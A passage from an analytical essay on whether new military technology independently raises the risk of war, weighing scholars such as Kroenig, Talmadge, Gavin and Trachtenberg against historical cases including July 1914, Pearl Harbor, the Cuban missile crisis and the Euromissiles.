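Walton and Gray also compare two crises before the First World War. Diplomats settled a confrontation over Morocco in 1911. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 led to a general war, although most thoughtful observers had expected another settlement. The balance of military power in Europe had not changed significantly between 1911 and 1914, so it can't explain why the two crises ended differently.

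Their own account of 1914 complicates this. They describe a German government that was confident in its army but worried that Russia's growth would soon make a two-front war unwinnable. Expecting the balance to shift can itself be a motive for war, even if the current balance is not changing. They also think it plausible that a more unequal balance would have made the crisis more stable. Ten more active German divisions might have persuaded Russia and France to abandon Serbia, though Walton and Gray stress that nobody can know. A defender of the threshold view can accept all of this, since a crisis was already under way, but it means that the comparison with 1911 does not show that military forces were unimportant in 1914.

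Walton and Gray give technology a much larger role in their account of sixteenth-century Europe. New seafaring technology enabled Columbus to reach the Americas, and the wealth Spain seized there paid for a long series of wars. Printing presses spread Martin Luther's criticisms of the Church and helped turn an argument among clergymen into a mass movement. More than a century of religious and dynastic warfare followed. Walton and Gray therefore include technology among the things that can create conditions for international instability.

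The ship and the printing press changed what rulers could afford and what people believed, which gave states new things to fight about. Neither made surprise attack more tempting. Walton and Gray's main objection is to a narrow preoccupation with arsenals, but their example is also a problem for the second premise, because technology helped to create states' aims as well as their means.

### Status quo and revisionist states

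Kroenig complains that scholars who study new weapons usually ask whether a technology would tempt some generic nuclear-armed state to strike first. He thinks they should ask which state is acquiring it and what that state wants, because states with different goals would use the same technology differently. He divides the major powers into status quo states, which are broadly satisfied with the existing international order, and revisionist states, which want to change it. He puts the United States and its allies in the first group and expects them to use a new advantage mainly to deter attacks; Russia and China are in the second, and he thinks they would be more likely to use one against their neighbours.

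He worries that regional wars could escalate. If new technology gives China a better chance of successfully invading Taiwan, or Russia a better chance of occupying part of Eastern Europe, either country's leaders may decide that they can seize the territory quickly and then use advanced defences to keep American forces from liberating it. The United States might well fight anyway, since abandoning an ally would cast doubt on its other commitments. Two nuclear powers would then be at war, and either might use nuclear weapons.

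This chain does not require a technology that can find or destroy nuclear missiles. Kroenig concludes that new technology poses a more widespread threat than other analysts have realised, because any weapon that shifts the local balance of power in Eastern Europe or the Indo-Pacific could endanger nuclear stability.

This conclusion is a strange one for the threshold view to rely on, because the weapon leads to the invasion that causes the crisis. The technology therefore raises P(crisis) in the identity that splits the chance of war between crisis years and calm years. Kroenig himself says that new military technology has led to conflict throughout history by shifting the balance of power. He denies only that a technology has the same effect regardless of who owns it.

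#### The crisis data

Kroenig's main historical evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, whose data list Moscow as the initiator of 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. If the weapons had been the main cause, one might expect both sides to have started crises about equally often, since both had them.

However, the count does not distinguish crises Moscow started out of fear from those it started out of ambition. Kroenig lists Cuba among the crises Moscow initiated. If Acton is right about Khrushchev's motives, the Soviet Union started that crisis partly out of fear for its own weapons.

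The figure is also weak evidence about new technology in particular. Testing the claim that a technological advantage makes revisionist states more aggressive would require comparing years when Moscow had gained such an advantage with years when it had not. Moscow was behind in long-range nuclear forces during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and the United States was still clearly ahead in deliverable warheads when arms talks opened in 1969. Berlin can be reconciled with Kroenig's argument, because Soviet-bloc forces greatly outnumbered the Western garrison. Cuba is harder to reconcile with it, because the United States also had the local advantage there.

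#### Whose status quo?

Kroenig mostly avoids making his theory true by definition, because he identifies revisionist states by their existing disputes and stated aims rather than by whether they have used a new weapon to attack somebody. China, for example, has not ruled out using force to take Taiwan, and Vladimir Putin has called the Soviet collapse a geopolitical catastrophe.

The sorting still depends on what counts as the status quo. Kroenig writes that after the Cold War the United States used its position to deepen and expand the order it led, and that former members of the Soviet bloc joined NATO. The Russian government saw that expansion as a change to the status quo. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson, Acton reports that Russia's 2010 military doctrine ranked attempts to destabilise states and regions, and to undermine strategic stability, as the second most serious military threat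 to the country. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, refused further nuclear cuts unless negotiators dealt with everything that affected strategic stability, including missile defences and non-nuclear strategic weapons. Moscow evidently did not think American technology was stabilising. Chinese leaders, who consider Taiwan part of China, would presumably say they were defending their own territory.

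Deterrence depends on what each side believes. A Russian general who thinks, even wrongly, that an American system threatens his missiles may put them on higher alert whatever Washington intends. Kroenig finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States or its allies using a new advantage to attack Russia or China, but his conclusion holds only if people in Moscow and Beijing also think such an attack is unlikely.

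His evidence for American restraint is that the United States did not attack its great-power rivals or their allies after the Cold War, when it had a large technological lead. It did fight in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, none of which had nuclear weapons. Either American aims or the rivals' ability to retaliate may explain the difference. Both of the rivals he has in mind were nuclear powers, so the record is consistent with either explanation.

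#### Whether a weapon can change what a state wants

Kroenig says that technology rarely changes a state's objectives, but he allows that "enhanced power can result in greater ambition". He writes that for decades Chinese leaders followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide their country's capabilities and bide their time, then became more assertive under Xi Jinping. They may have had the same aims all along and waited until they could achieve them. But if their aims grew with their power, technology can help turn a satisfied state into a revisionist one.

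In the earlier example, suppose a weapon raises the chance of success from 30% to only 38%. The expected gain is 38, which is less than the cost of 40, so the state still does not attack. But if the weapon also makes its leaders more ambitious, so that v rises from 100 to 110, the expected gain becomes 41.8 and the state attacks. An analyst who had classified the state by its old aims would have predicted peace.

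A more moderate claim survives these objections, namely that the same weapon matters more in some rivalries than in others. One can accept this without deciding in advance which governments are the aggressors. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition, argues that competitive pressures do not affect all nuclear states equally, and that competition is less intense where the pressures are modest.

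### Technology as a link in the chain

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge looked at a later stage, after a war has begun, and asked whether new technology causes escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Her framework covers vertical escalation, in which the fighting becomes more intense, and horizontal escalation, in which it spreads to new fronts. It also distinguishes intentional escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to escalate the war.

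Technology might be an independent cause of escalation, so that leaders escalate because a new weapon has made it possible or tempting. Or it might be what social scientists call an intervening variable, a link between some earlier cause and the result. In that case leaders first want to be able to escalate, for political or strategic reasons, and then look for weapons that will let them. Threats to escalate should follow improvements in weapons if technology is the independent cause, but they can come first if it is the intervening variable.

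Talmadge examined three Cold War cases and found that they largely cast doubt on technology as an independent, primary cause of escalation. She concluded that technology is more likely to be "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

One of Talmadge's cases is MC 48, a strategy that NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices, an online magazine about security in the region, summarises the case in a discussion of her article. The escalation was intentional and vertical, since NATO was threatening massive nuclear retaliation, but the technology for carrying out the threat was still rudimentary. By the time the weapons had improved enough to make the plan feasible, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalating. Talmadge writes that technology and threats "moved in opposite directions", which is hard to explain if better weapons made leaders want to escalate.

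MC 48 is strong evidence against the simple idea that better weapons make their owners more willing to use them. But NATO never carried it out, so the case is about threats and plans, not escalation in an actual war. The Soviet arsenal was also growing, from 25 atomic weapons in 1951 to 120 by 1953, according to Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson. This made retaliation more dangerous and gave NATO more reason to be careful. If that is why NATO's leaders grew cautious, technology was still changing what they wanted to do, but through the Soviet arsenal rather than their own.

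Talmadge gives technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, especially where a weapon makes leaders think they would gain by moving first. Even there, she says the main cause is their decision to use such weapons to manipulate risk. When Schelling advised Kennedy over Berlin, for example, he proposed deliberately creating a danger that nobody could have been sure of controlling.

#### What "rarely sufficient" concedes

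A cause can be necessary without being sufficient. Kroenig's arsonist needs a motive as well as fire, but he cannot burn anything down without fire. If an escalation would not have happened without a technology, a government could have prevented it by keeping that technology out of the war. Someone who holds the independent-cause view could be content with showing that technology is necessary in this sense.

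The finding that technology is rarely sufficient to cause a war does not show that politics matters more, because political motives are rarely sufficient either. The governments that settled the Moroccan crisis in 1911, for example, had serious disputes and did not fight. Talmadge's stronger point is that the intention usually comes before the weapon, though this depends on how well her cases represent others. "Rarely" also allows for exceptions, and a single exception involving nuclear weapons might be catastrophic.

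A South Asian Voices article applies her framework to India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil sector of Kashmir. The article argues that nuclear weapons did not instigate this, because Pakistan was using an old operational plan and had wanted to internationalise the Kashmir dispute since before it had the bomb. But an unchanged motive cannot explain why Pakistan acted when it did. If Pakistan had the plan for years but used it only after the tests, the new weapons may have removed whatever had held it back. Other circumstances could also have changed, so the timing does not show whether the weapons were responsible.

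In the other example, from 2019, India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan after an attack at Pulwama in Kashmir. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later lamented that the air force did not yet have its new Rafale fighters, which can engage targets about 300 kilometres away. The Rafales were therefore not necessary for India to escalate, though the example doesn't show whether India would have gone further with them.

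The article itself expresses doubt that Cold War lessons apply completely to India and Pakistan. The two countries are neighbours, they are less evenly matched than the superpowers were, and they often skirmish on their contested borders. A modest improvement in one side's weapons could therefore frighten the other more than it would have in the Cold War, which gives technology "a greater degree of independence" as a cause.

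The main limitation of Talmadge's study for the question of calm years is that it examines escalation within wars, where a political conflict is always present. It can show how much technology adds to a conflict, but not what technology would do without one. Her cases concern how bad a war becomes once it has started, so they do not test the identity's terms P(crisis) and P(war given no crisis). South Asian Voices calls for research on how technological shifts in the balance of power affect decisions in peacetime, which would provide the evidence the threshold view still lacks.

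### Do weapons have effects of their own?

Both sides of the debate tend to treat a weapon's effect as built in. *Products of patrons and producers* criticises this approach as technologically deterministic. It argues that analysts treat emerging technologies as finished objects with fixed characteristics and predetermined strategic effects, and so overlook the long process in which people decide what to build and why. The article proposes a "sociotechnical" framework that covers the technical characteristics that shape how an innovation develops, the strategic reasoning that shapes its use, and the social dynamics that influence how people perceive, develop and deploy it.

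The article's example is hypersonic weapons, missiles that manoeuvre in flight and travel at more than five times the speed of sound. It finds that they have a long and uneven history, shaped by technical constraints, rival strategic rationales and the interests of organisations, although commentators often describe them as a sudden disruption. Their effects on deterrence depend on context. A government that fears its rival's missile defences might want a hypersonic missile to be sure of retaliating, while another might want one to destroy a distant target with little warning. Improving a state's ability to retaliate strengthens deterrence, but threatening the other side's missiles may weaken it, and it can be hard to tell from outside which purpose a programme serves.

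This undermines the premise that weapons are instruments of a state's political aims, although it seems at first to favour the threshold view by putting people and their purposes ahead of machines. If a military service backs a programme to protect its budget, or engineers pursue it because it looks feasible, the resulting weapon may frighten a rival even though no government built it with that rival in mind. The danger would then come from neither a dispute between states nor the technology alone.

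The criticism has limits too, because context can change a weapon's purpose but not all of its effects. A missile with ten warheads threatens more silos than a missile with one, whatever the designers intended. A rival's planners will take that into account, because intentions can change faster than missiles can. So it seems that physical characteristics set the range of possible effects, and people and circumstances determine where in that range a weapon falls.

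### Optimum instability

Some strategists accept that weapons affect the chance of a crisis but think the fear they cause can be useful. In *Give Instability a Chance?*, the political scientist Rovner (2020) traces the term "optimum instability" to a RAND report from near the end of the Cold War. The idea is to make an adversary's leaders believe that their own nuclear forces are slightly insecure. Leaders who felt too secure might start a conventional war, confident that nobody would dare to escalate, while leaders who felt too insecure might lash out in fear.

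The hope is that slightly nervous leaders will avoid crises, reconsider their foreign policy and defend their forces with money they might otherwise have spent on threatening others. An American promise to defend allies is also more credible if the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear war, and allies who believe the promise have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Rovner finds this logic in American targeting policy as far back as the 1970s, regardless of what officials said in public about stability.

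Kroenig makes the related argument that when two states are roughly equal in power, each may think it would win, which makes a settlement harder to reach. He cites research linking parity with conflict and uneven balances with peace, and suggests that obvious nuclear superiority may be more stable than equality. The early arms-control theorists, however, would have worried about what the weaker side might do in a panic.

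Neither argument fits the threshold view, because in both the state of the two arsenals affects whether a crisis happens at all. If making a rival's missiles less secure can lower the probability of a crisis, it is hard to see why other changes in weapons could not raise it. Supporters of optimum instability therefore agree with Wohlstetter and Schelling that weapons have effects of their own, but disagree about whether those effects are stabilising or destabilising.

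The table uses invented numbers to show how an optimum could arise. It assumes for the moment that war never starts without a crisis.

| Insecurity of the rival's forces | Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance that a crisis leads to war | Yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Slight | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Severe | 6% | 20% | 1.2% |

Slight insecurity makes each crisis more dangerous but prevents enough crises to lower the overall risk of war. Severe insecurity prevents few additional crises and makes each one much more dangerous. The policy works only if a government can create slight insecurity and keep it at that level.

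Rovner doubts that governments can do this with any precision. They would have to create the right amount of uncertainty in foreign leaders and judge, as events unfolded, how those leaders were reacting. Some of the expected benefits may also conflict. A threatened rival is supposed to reason more carefully about its interests, but its officials are also supposed to fall into damaging infighting, which would make careful reasoning harder. Military planners may study the balance of forces closely while political leaders rely on their own beliefs about an enemy's intentions, so pressure that has the desired effect on long-term defence budgets might do harm in a crisis.

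He expects the approach to succeed only in rare circumstances, and thinks it is most likely to work against an adversary with vulnerable weapons and a secure government. An adversary with large, dispersed and well-protected forces is a poor target because it has little reason to feel insecure. A leader who fears enemies at home is also a poor target, because such a leader may be unable to back down safely and might even escalate to rally support.

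The table also leaves out the risk of war in years without a crisis. In those years, a rival that feels slightly insecure may take precautions that make a mistaken launch more likely. If this raised the chance of war in such a year from zero to 0.3%, the yearly chance of war in the middle row would rise from 0.4% to about 0.68%, higher than with no insecurity.

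## What the record of wars and crises shows

If the independent-cause view is right, history should contain some wars or crises that would not have happened if the politics had been the same but the weapons different. Historians cannot test this directly, so any answer relies on a judgement about what would probably have happened, such as whether the crisis of July 1914 would still have led to war if trains had been slower.

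In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues began from a mistaken view of the past, relying on simplified accounts of the First World War and Pearl Harbor. He finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars.

### July 1914

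After the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, and Germany supported it. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. The railway was the most important technology because armies travelled to the front by train, on schedules worked out years in advance.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would leave its eastern border thinly defended, defeat France, and then turn east. This depended on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. The plan would fail if Russia had already mobilised when the fighting began, so German generals could not wait while Russia prepared. Russia's army was slower to mobilise, which gave Russia good reason to start early and in secret.

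In the popular account, these schedules left politicians no choice about going to war. Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* (1962) that heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". If this account is right, the First World War would be the best example of military technology causing a war that no government wanted.

Most historians no longer believe that the First World War began by accident. Quackenbush (2023) writes that modern research traces the war to deliberate choices, though theories of deterrence still rely on the idea of accidental war. In *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, published by Texas National Security Review, Gavin compares the leaders of 1914 to people who played bad poker but knew what cards they held.

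In *New Light on 1914?*, a debate over the evidence (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that leaders on both sides accepted the risk of war. Russian ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to stand by Serbia even if it meant fighting, and ordered secret preparations for mobilisation. On 6 August, just after the war began, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, thought "the worst thing that could happen to us" would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because he expected France to win.

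Trachtenberg criticised the strategists' reading of 1914 in his 2000 paper "The 'Accidental War' Question". In a passage that Gavin quotes, he argues that they wrongly concluded that the military system had overwhelmed the political process, when they should have asked "what should have been done politically". But his 2017 essay gives the mobilisations a larger role than this criticism might suggest.

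On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse every day as its likely opponents prepared. The next day the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. He had thought the Russians were bluffing. At three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. By 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would not support them if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Russia had ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and there was no time left to negotiate.

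Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation stopped a political process that would normally have led to an agreement, but he adds that earlier military measures had started that process. Bethmann looked for a settlement only when Russian preparations convinced him that the danger was real. Slower armies would have given the diplomats more time to negotiate, but might also have put less pressure on them to do so.

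Other scholars assign military plans a larger role. The National Interest's *The Great War* attributes the war to an accumulation of errors, including Russia's premature mobilisation and, above all, the Schlieffen Plan. Van Evera (1984) emphasises Europeans' beliefs about their weapons. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars. If Van Evera is right, governments hurried because they misunderstood technology that should have made them more patient.

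The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the 2017 forum, thinks the order of the mobilisations is a distraction. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a view between deliberate war and accident, in which Germany intended a continental war but not the world war that followed.

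If every army in Europe had needed two months to mobilise, Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to punish Serbia and would probably have attacked it. Whether the great powers would have joined in depends on Germany's intentions. If Bethmann's change of course was sincere, he and Grey would have had several weeks to negotiate a settlement. If Copeland is right, Germany would have found another way to start the war. The mobilisation schedules probably made a general war more likely that week, but they did not create the crisis. In terms of the identity, they raised P(war given crisis), as the threshold view would predict.

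### Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 was the model for the "bolt from the blue", a massive attack without warning that American strategists feared in the 1950s. The attack surprised the American fleet, but the American government was not surprised to be at war with Japan. For months the United States had insisted that Japan renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in Southeast Asia and leave China, while cutting it off economically. Gavin says everyone involved understood that this made war very likely. He compares it to demanding, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union abandon Eastern Europe while denying it resources it needed to survive.

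The diary of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, supports this reading. Trachtenberg's essay in the forum by Jervis and colleagues quotes an entry from 25 November, in which President Roosevelt asked how to manoeuvre the Japanese into "firing the first shot" without too much danger to the United States. American officials thought an attack on the Philippines far more likely than one on Hawaii, and Japan did attack the Philippines a few hours after striking Hawaii.

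Aircraft carriers allowed Japan to strike a fleet thousands of miles away. Without them, Japan would probably have started the war in the Philippines and Southeast Asia, without attacking Pearl Harbor. Carriers therefore influenced where the war began and how badly the first day went for the United States, but they seem unlikely to have caused the war.

Pearl Harbor is better evidence for a narrower claim by Wohlstetter, that an enemy may destroy a powerful force before anyone can use it. The United States knew that war was near but misjudged when and where the attack would come, and it lost battleships as a result. A government that foresaw a nuclear war might make the same mistake, so political warning is a poor substitute for well-protected weapons. But this argument concerns how a war would go once a government had decided to start one.

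Gavin makes the same point about Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, which Stalin failed to anticipate although the signs had been clear for months. He concludes that attacks unconnected to an unfolding political process are extremely rare. By the 1960s, satellites had also made it much harder to prepare a massive attack in secret.

### How often states attack out of fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

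All three wars began when tensions were already high. In 1950 American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. In 1967 Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. If Copeland is right that Germany fought in 1914 to avoid a later decline, only two of the three wars were pre-emptive.

Preemptive wars, which states start because they fear an imminent attack, and preventive wars, which they start because they expect to be weaker later, together make up between 19% and 33% of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, depending on the coding rules. Fear of decline seems to be a much more common motive than fear of an imminent attack.

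Reiter argues that the number is low because attacking first does a state political harm. The events of 1914 and 1941 support his explanation. On 30 July 1914 French ministers agreed, for the sake of public opinion, to "let the Germans put themselves in the wrong". They valued national unity and British support more than a head start, and Roosevelt's government reasoned similarly in 1941. A state can let its enemy strike first only if it expects to survive the attack. France in 1914 could lose the opening battles and keep fighting, whereas a state with 100 vulnerable missile silos might lose its whole deterrent in half an hour.

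First-strike advantages can also contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this using the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would do each of them damage worth 20. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Both would accept any division that gives each of them at least 30, so state A's share could be anything from 30 to 70.

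Now suppose whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning. Attacking is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so each side insists on at least 40, and A's share has to be between 40 and 60. If the first attacker has a 70% chance, each side insists on 50, and only an equal division satisfies both. Above 70%, no division is enough for both, and war follows even though both would have been better off with a settlement.

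Only the last situation produces a purely preemptive war, and advantages that large are rare. But governments are more likely to miss a range of 20 than a range of 40, especially when each is guessing at what the other would accept. A historian would classify a war that began after failed negotiations as political, although a smaller first-strike advantage might have left enough room for an agreement. Reiter's count is strong evidence that fear of imminent attack seldom starts wars by itself, but it could understate how much first-strike advantages contribute to other wars.

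### Arms races with and without war

The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century was between the British and French navies. Steam engines and iron armour were making older warships obsolete, so each side had reason to fear that the other would pull ahead. According to Gavin, the race did not lead to war or anything close to it. The wars Britain and France fought in these years were against powers with which they had no arms race, and in the Crimean War they fought Russia as allies.

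The outcome would presumably have been the same without the new ships. The two countries were rivals, but neither wanted anything worth a war with the other. This is a counterexample to the idea that rapid technical change must lead rivals to war, though one peaceful race is not enough to show that races are generally harmless.

The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 is the usual example of an arms race that led to war, but Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), notes that Britain had won the race by 1912 and calls it "facile" to say that the race directly precipitated the war. For the US-Soviet race, Gavin cites a Pentagon-commissioned study of the years 1945 to 1972, based partly on classified documents, that largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for either side's decisions about its forces. China hardly raced at all. For decades it seemed fairly relaxed about facing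 two rivals with far larger nuclear arsenals, which is not what one would expect from Wohlstetter's reasoning.

Statistical studies have produced conflicting results. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that were accompanied by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. If that result held up, arms races would be a very good predictor of war.

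One problem was that Wallace counted many of the pairs of countries that fought in the world wars as separate cases, so those two wars supplied much of the evidence. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different rules for counting disputes and arms races, about one in four disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with about one in seven of the rest. Most of the wars in his data did not follow an arms race.

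Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would not show which causes the other, because governments that expect to fight tend to buy weapons. Gavin reports that many scholars see arms races as responses to political circumstances, and often as signals to an adversary. Both statistical studies also start from disputes that were already serious. They can suggest whether an arms race makes a dispute more likely to become a war, but they cannot show whether it creates disputes or makes war more likely in calm years.

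#### Does the kind of weapon matter?

In the 1970s Jervis argued that war is more likely when technology, geography and politics make attacking cheaper and more effective. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, calls this one of the most influential arguments in the study of international relations. On this argument, technology has its own effect on the risk of war, but weapons that favour defenders should reduce that risk.

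It is hard to tell whether a weapon favours attackers or defenders. Istomin (2022), in *Innovation Mirage*, gives the example of castles, which normally protected local lords from stronger rulers, but which Edward I of England built in the late thirteenth century to conquer Wales. In the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union used tanks to defend as well as to attack. Istomin also notes that one world war began when defenders supposedly had the advantage and the other when attackers supposedly did.

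He proposes that any major new weapon is dangerous because nobody yet knows what it will do. Two states may disagree about which is stronger, or a weaker state may expect the weapon to make up for its smaller numbers. A state may also fear that its best opportunity is passing. He reviews European history from the late eighteenth to the mid-twentieth century and the superpower crises of the Cold War, and reports that significant technological change preceded every large-scale clash and that peace coincided with technological stagnation.

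This is probably the reading of the historical record that most favours the independent-cause view, but it is not very secure. Weapons have changed so often since the mid-nineteenth century that some innovation would have preceded almost any war. Istomin himself says that arsenals did not change significantly in the first half of that century, a period that included both the Napoleonic Wars and a long peace. He could answer that the important changes came before 1800, but a theory is difficult to disprove if the analyst can choose how long the gap between innovation and war may be. In his explanation, new weapons also lead to war by causing states to misjudge political and military prospects, so a state would still need something to fight about.

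### When the deployment is the crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 looks like a clear case of weapons producing a crisis, since it would not have happened if the Soviet Union had not been installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000 (Bernstein, *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*), and few of the Soviet weapons could reach American territory. Missiles in Cuba would have reduced this disadvantage quickly and cheaply.

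Kennedy's remarks suggest that the military balance was not his main concern. In September he had said that the United States would not allow such missiles in Cuba. On 16 October he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care." But having made the commitment, he thought that ignoring a challenge to it would increase the risks. The same missiles might have caused much less trouble if he had not made it.

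Glaeser, in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, considers it scandalous that the two governments came to the brink of nuclear war over relatively minor strategic and political gains, and he looks for an explanation in how their institutions interacted. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, also examines how malfunctioning military organisations might have caused an inadvertent nuclear war, since people at many levels of both militaries could affect events. Both accounts help to explain why the crisis was so dangerous once it had started, more than why it started.

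The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports a limited form of the view that military technology can destabilise deterrence on its own. Khrushchev would have had much less reason to put missiles in Cuba if the Soviet Union had already possessed a secure long-range force. The imbalance in weapons made a crisis more likely by giving him a motive for the deployment, which turned a standing rivalry into an acute confrontation. But he also wanted to protect a new ally from an American invasion, and he might have sent conventional forces to do that even without the imbalance. The dispute over Berlin was also still unsettled, and both leaders were using the missiles for political ends.

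The crisis also ended without war, partly because leaders held back. American officials chose not to retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane over Cuba. CNAS (2024) uses this example to argue that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Allison (2014), in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?*, says that Kennedy thought about 1914 during the crisis and several times changed what he was inclined to do so that he would not repeat the mistakes leaders made then. If historians are right about 1914, some of his caution may have come from a mistaken account of that year.

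Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that unless Taiwan and the United States understand that accidents don't cause wars, they will be so tentative that they weaken deterrence. But accidental wars may be rare partly because leaders have feared them. A government that stopped worrying might also stop taking the precautions that Kennedy took.

#### The Euromissiles

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, against Western Europe. Europeans feared "decoupling", meaning that the United States might not risk its own cities to defend theirs. NATO responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles. Gavin calls the result the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

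The historian Susan Colbourn, whom Gavin quotes, points out that some features of the SS-20 and the Pershing II should have been reassuring by the usual technical standards. American negotiators had proposed mobility and reduced vulnerability as criteria for strategic stability during earlier arms talks, so Soviet officials could say that the SS-20 was consistent with the arms-control process.

Mobility protects a missile from attack but does not make it less threatening to the people within its range. The Pershing II was hard to find and also accurate enough for counterforce attacks, so the mobility that reassured NATO's planners would not have reassured Soviet planners. The technical criteria were therefore incomplete, which is a separate problem from Gavin's charge that they left out politics. He is surely right, however, that the alarm in Western Europe was about the American promise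 to defend it. A Soviet missile that could reach Bonn but not Washington raised doubts about the alliance that a count of surviving silos would not have measured.

Without the SS-20, the superpowers would still have competed in Africa and Asia, and their relations would probably still have worsened in the late 1970s, but the confrontation in Europe would have been much less likely. As in Cuba, a decision about weapons produced a crisis in an existing rivalry, but this time neither side threatened to attack unless the other withdrew. They argued, negotiated and deployed missiles over several years. Kennedy's public commitment and the speed of events in 1962 seem to explain the difference better than any feature of the missiles.

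Weapons can also fail to frighten an adversary. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Nixon administration put American nuclear forces on alert to send Moscow a signal. Gavin says in the interview with Texas National Security Review that Soviet records show no sign that anyone there picked it up.

### Limits on weapons and the end of disputes

Gavin thinks the sequence of events counts against the view that weapons were a major source of danger in themselves. If they had been, limiting them should have made the superpowers safer even while their disputes continued. The Berlin crisis ended in 1963 with a set of partly unspoken bargains, which Trachtenberg has called a "constructed peace". The United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. American nuclear forces were still far superior at the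 time, a condition that arms-control theorists would have called unstable.

In 1972, when the two arsenals were much closer to equal, the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement limiting long-range missiles. These are usually seen as the high point of détente, the relaxation of tension between them. Détente collapsed over the following decade. Gavin quotes Henry Kissinger, who helped to negotiate the agreements as Nixon's national security adviser, as saying in a meeting that all crises had been "caused by political conditions, not by the arms race as such".

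Kissinger was not a neutral observer, since Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and believed it brought political advantages. The 1972 agreements were also a weak test of Schelling's recommendations, because they limited the number of missiles but left both sides free to improve them. The United States went on to invest in more accurate missiles, stealth and other counterforce technology. The limits on missile defence followed Schelling's logic, but the rest of the competition moved towards weapons that could make a first strike more attractive.

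The decline of détente is also weak evidence about the danger of war. Schelling had claimed that secure forces would make an attack less likely, not that they would make the two governments friendlier. For the reason Jervis gave, secure forces may even make crises more common, which theorists call the stability-instability paradox. Gavin argues only that political considerations shaped the relationship far more than the nuclear balance did, and he does not blame strategic stability for the end of détente.

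Gavin's account of Berlin also contains evidence that weapons can help cause a crisis. He suggests that West Germany's desire for nuclear weapons arguably led the Soviet Union to start this one. If that is right, fear of weapons that West Germany did not yet have helped to bring about one of the most dangerous confrontations of the Cold War, and a promise that the country would not acquire them helped to end it. The settlement was a political accommodation, as Gavin says, but it also limited weapons.

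The Soviet fear was specific to West Germany. Britain and France were also building nuclear forces, but Moscow did not provoke a comparable crisis over either. West Germany was different because it was half of a divided nation that wanted reunification, less than twenty years after the Second World War. Kroenig would say this confirms his point about who owns a weapon. But it supports the independent-cause view just as well, because Moscow would have had less reason to press its demands when it did if a West German bomb had been technically impossible.

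### No nuclear wars to compare

Historians can compare the July crisis, which ended in war, with crises that ended peacefully. For nuclear deterrence they have only the peaceful cases, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. So nobody knows whether the first such war would follow a long political crisis, as the threshold view expects, or start in a way that no earlier war did.

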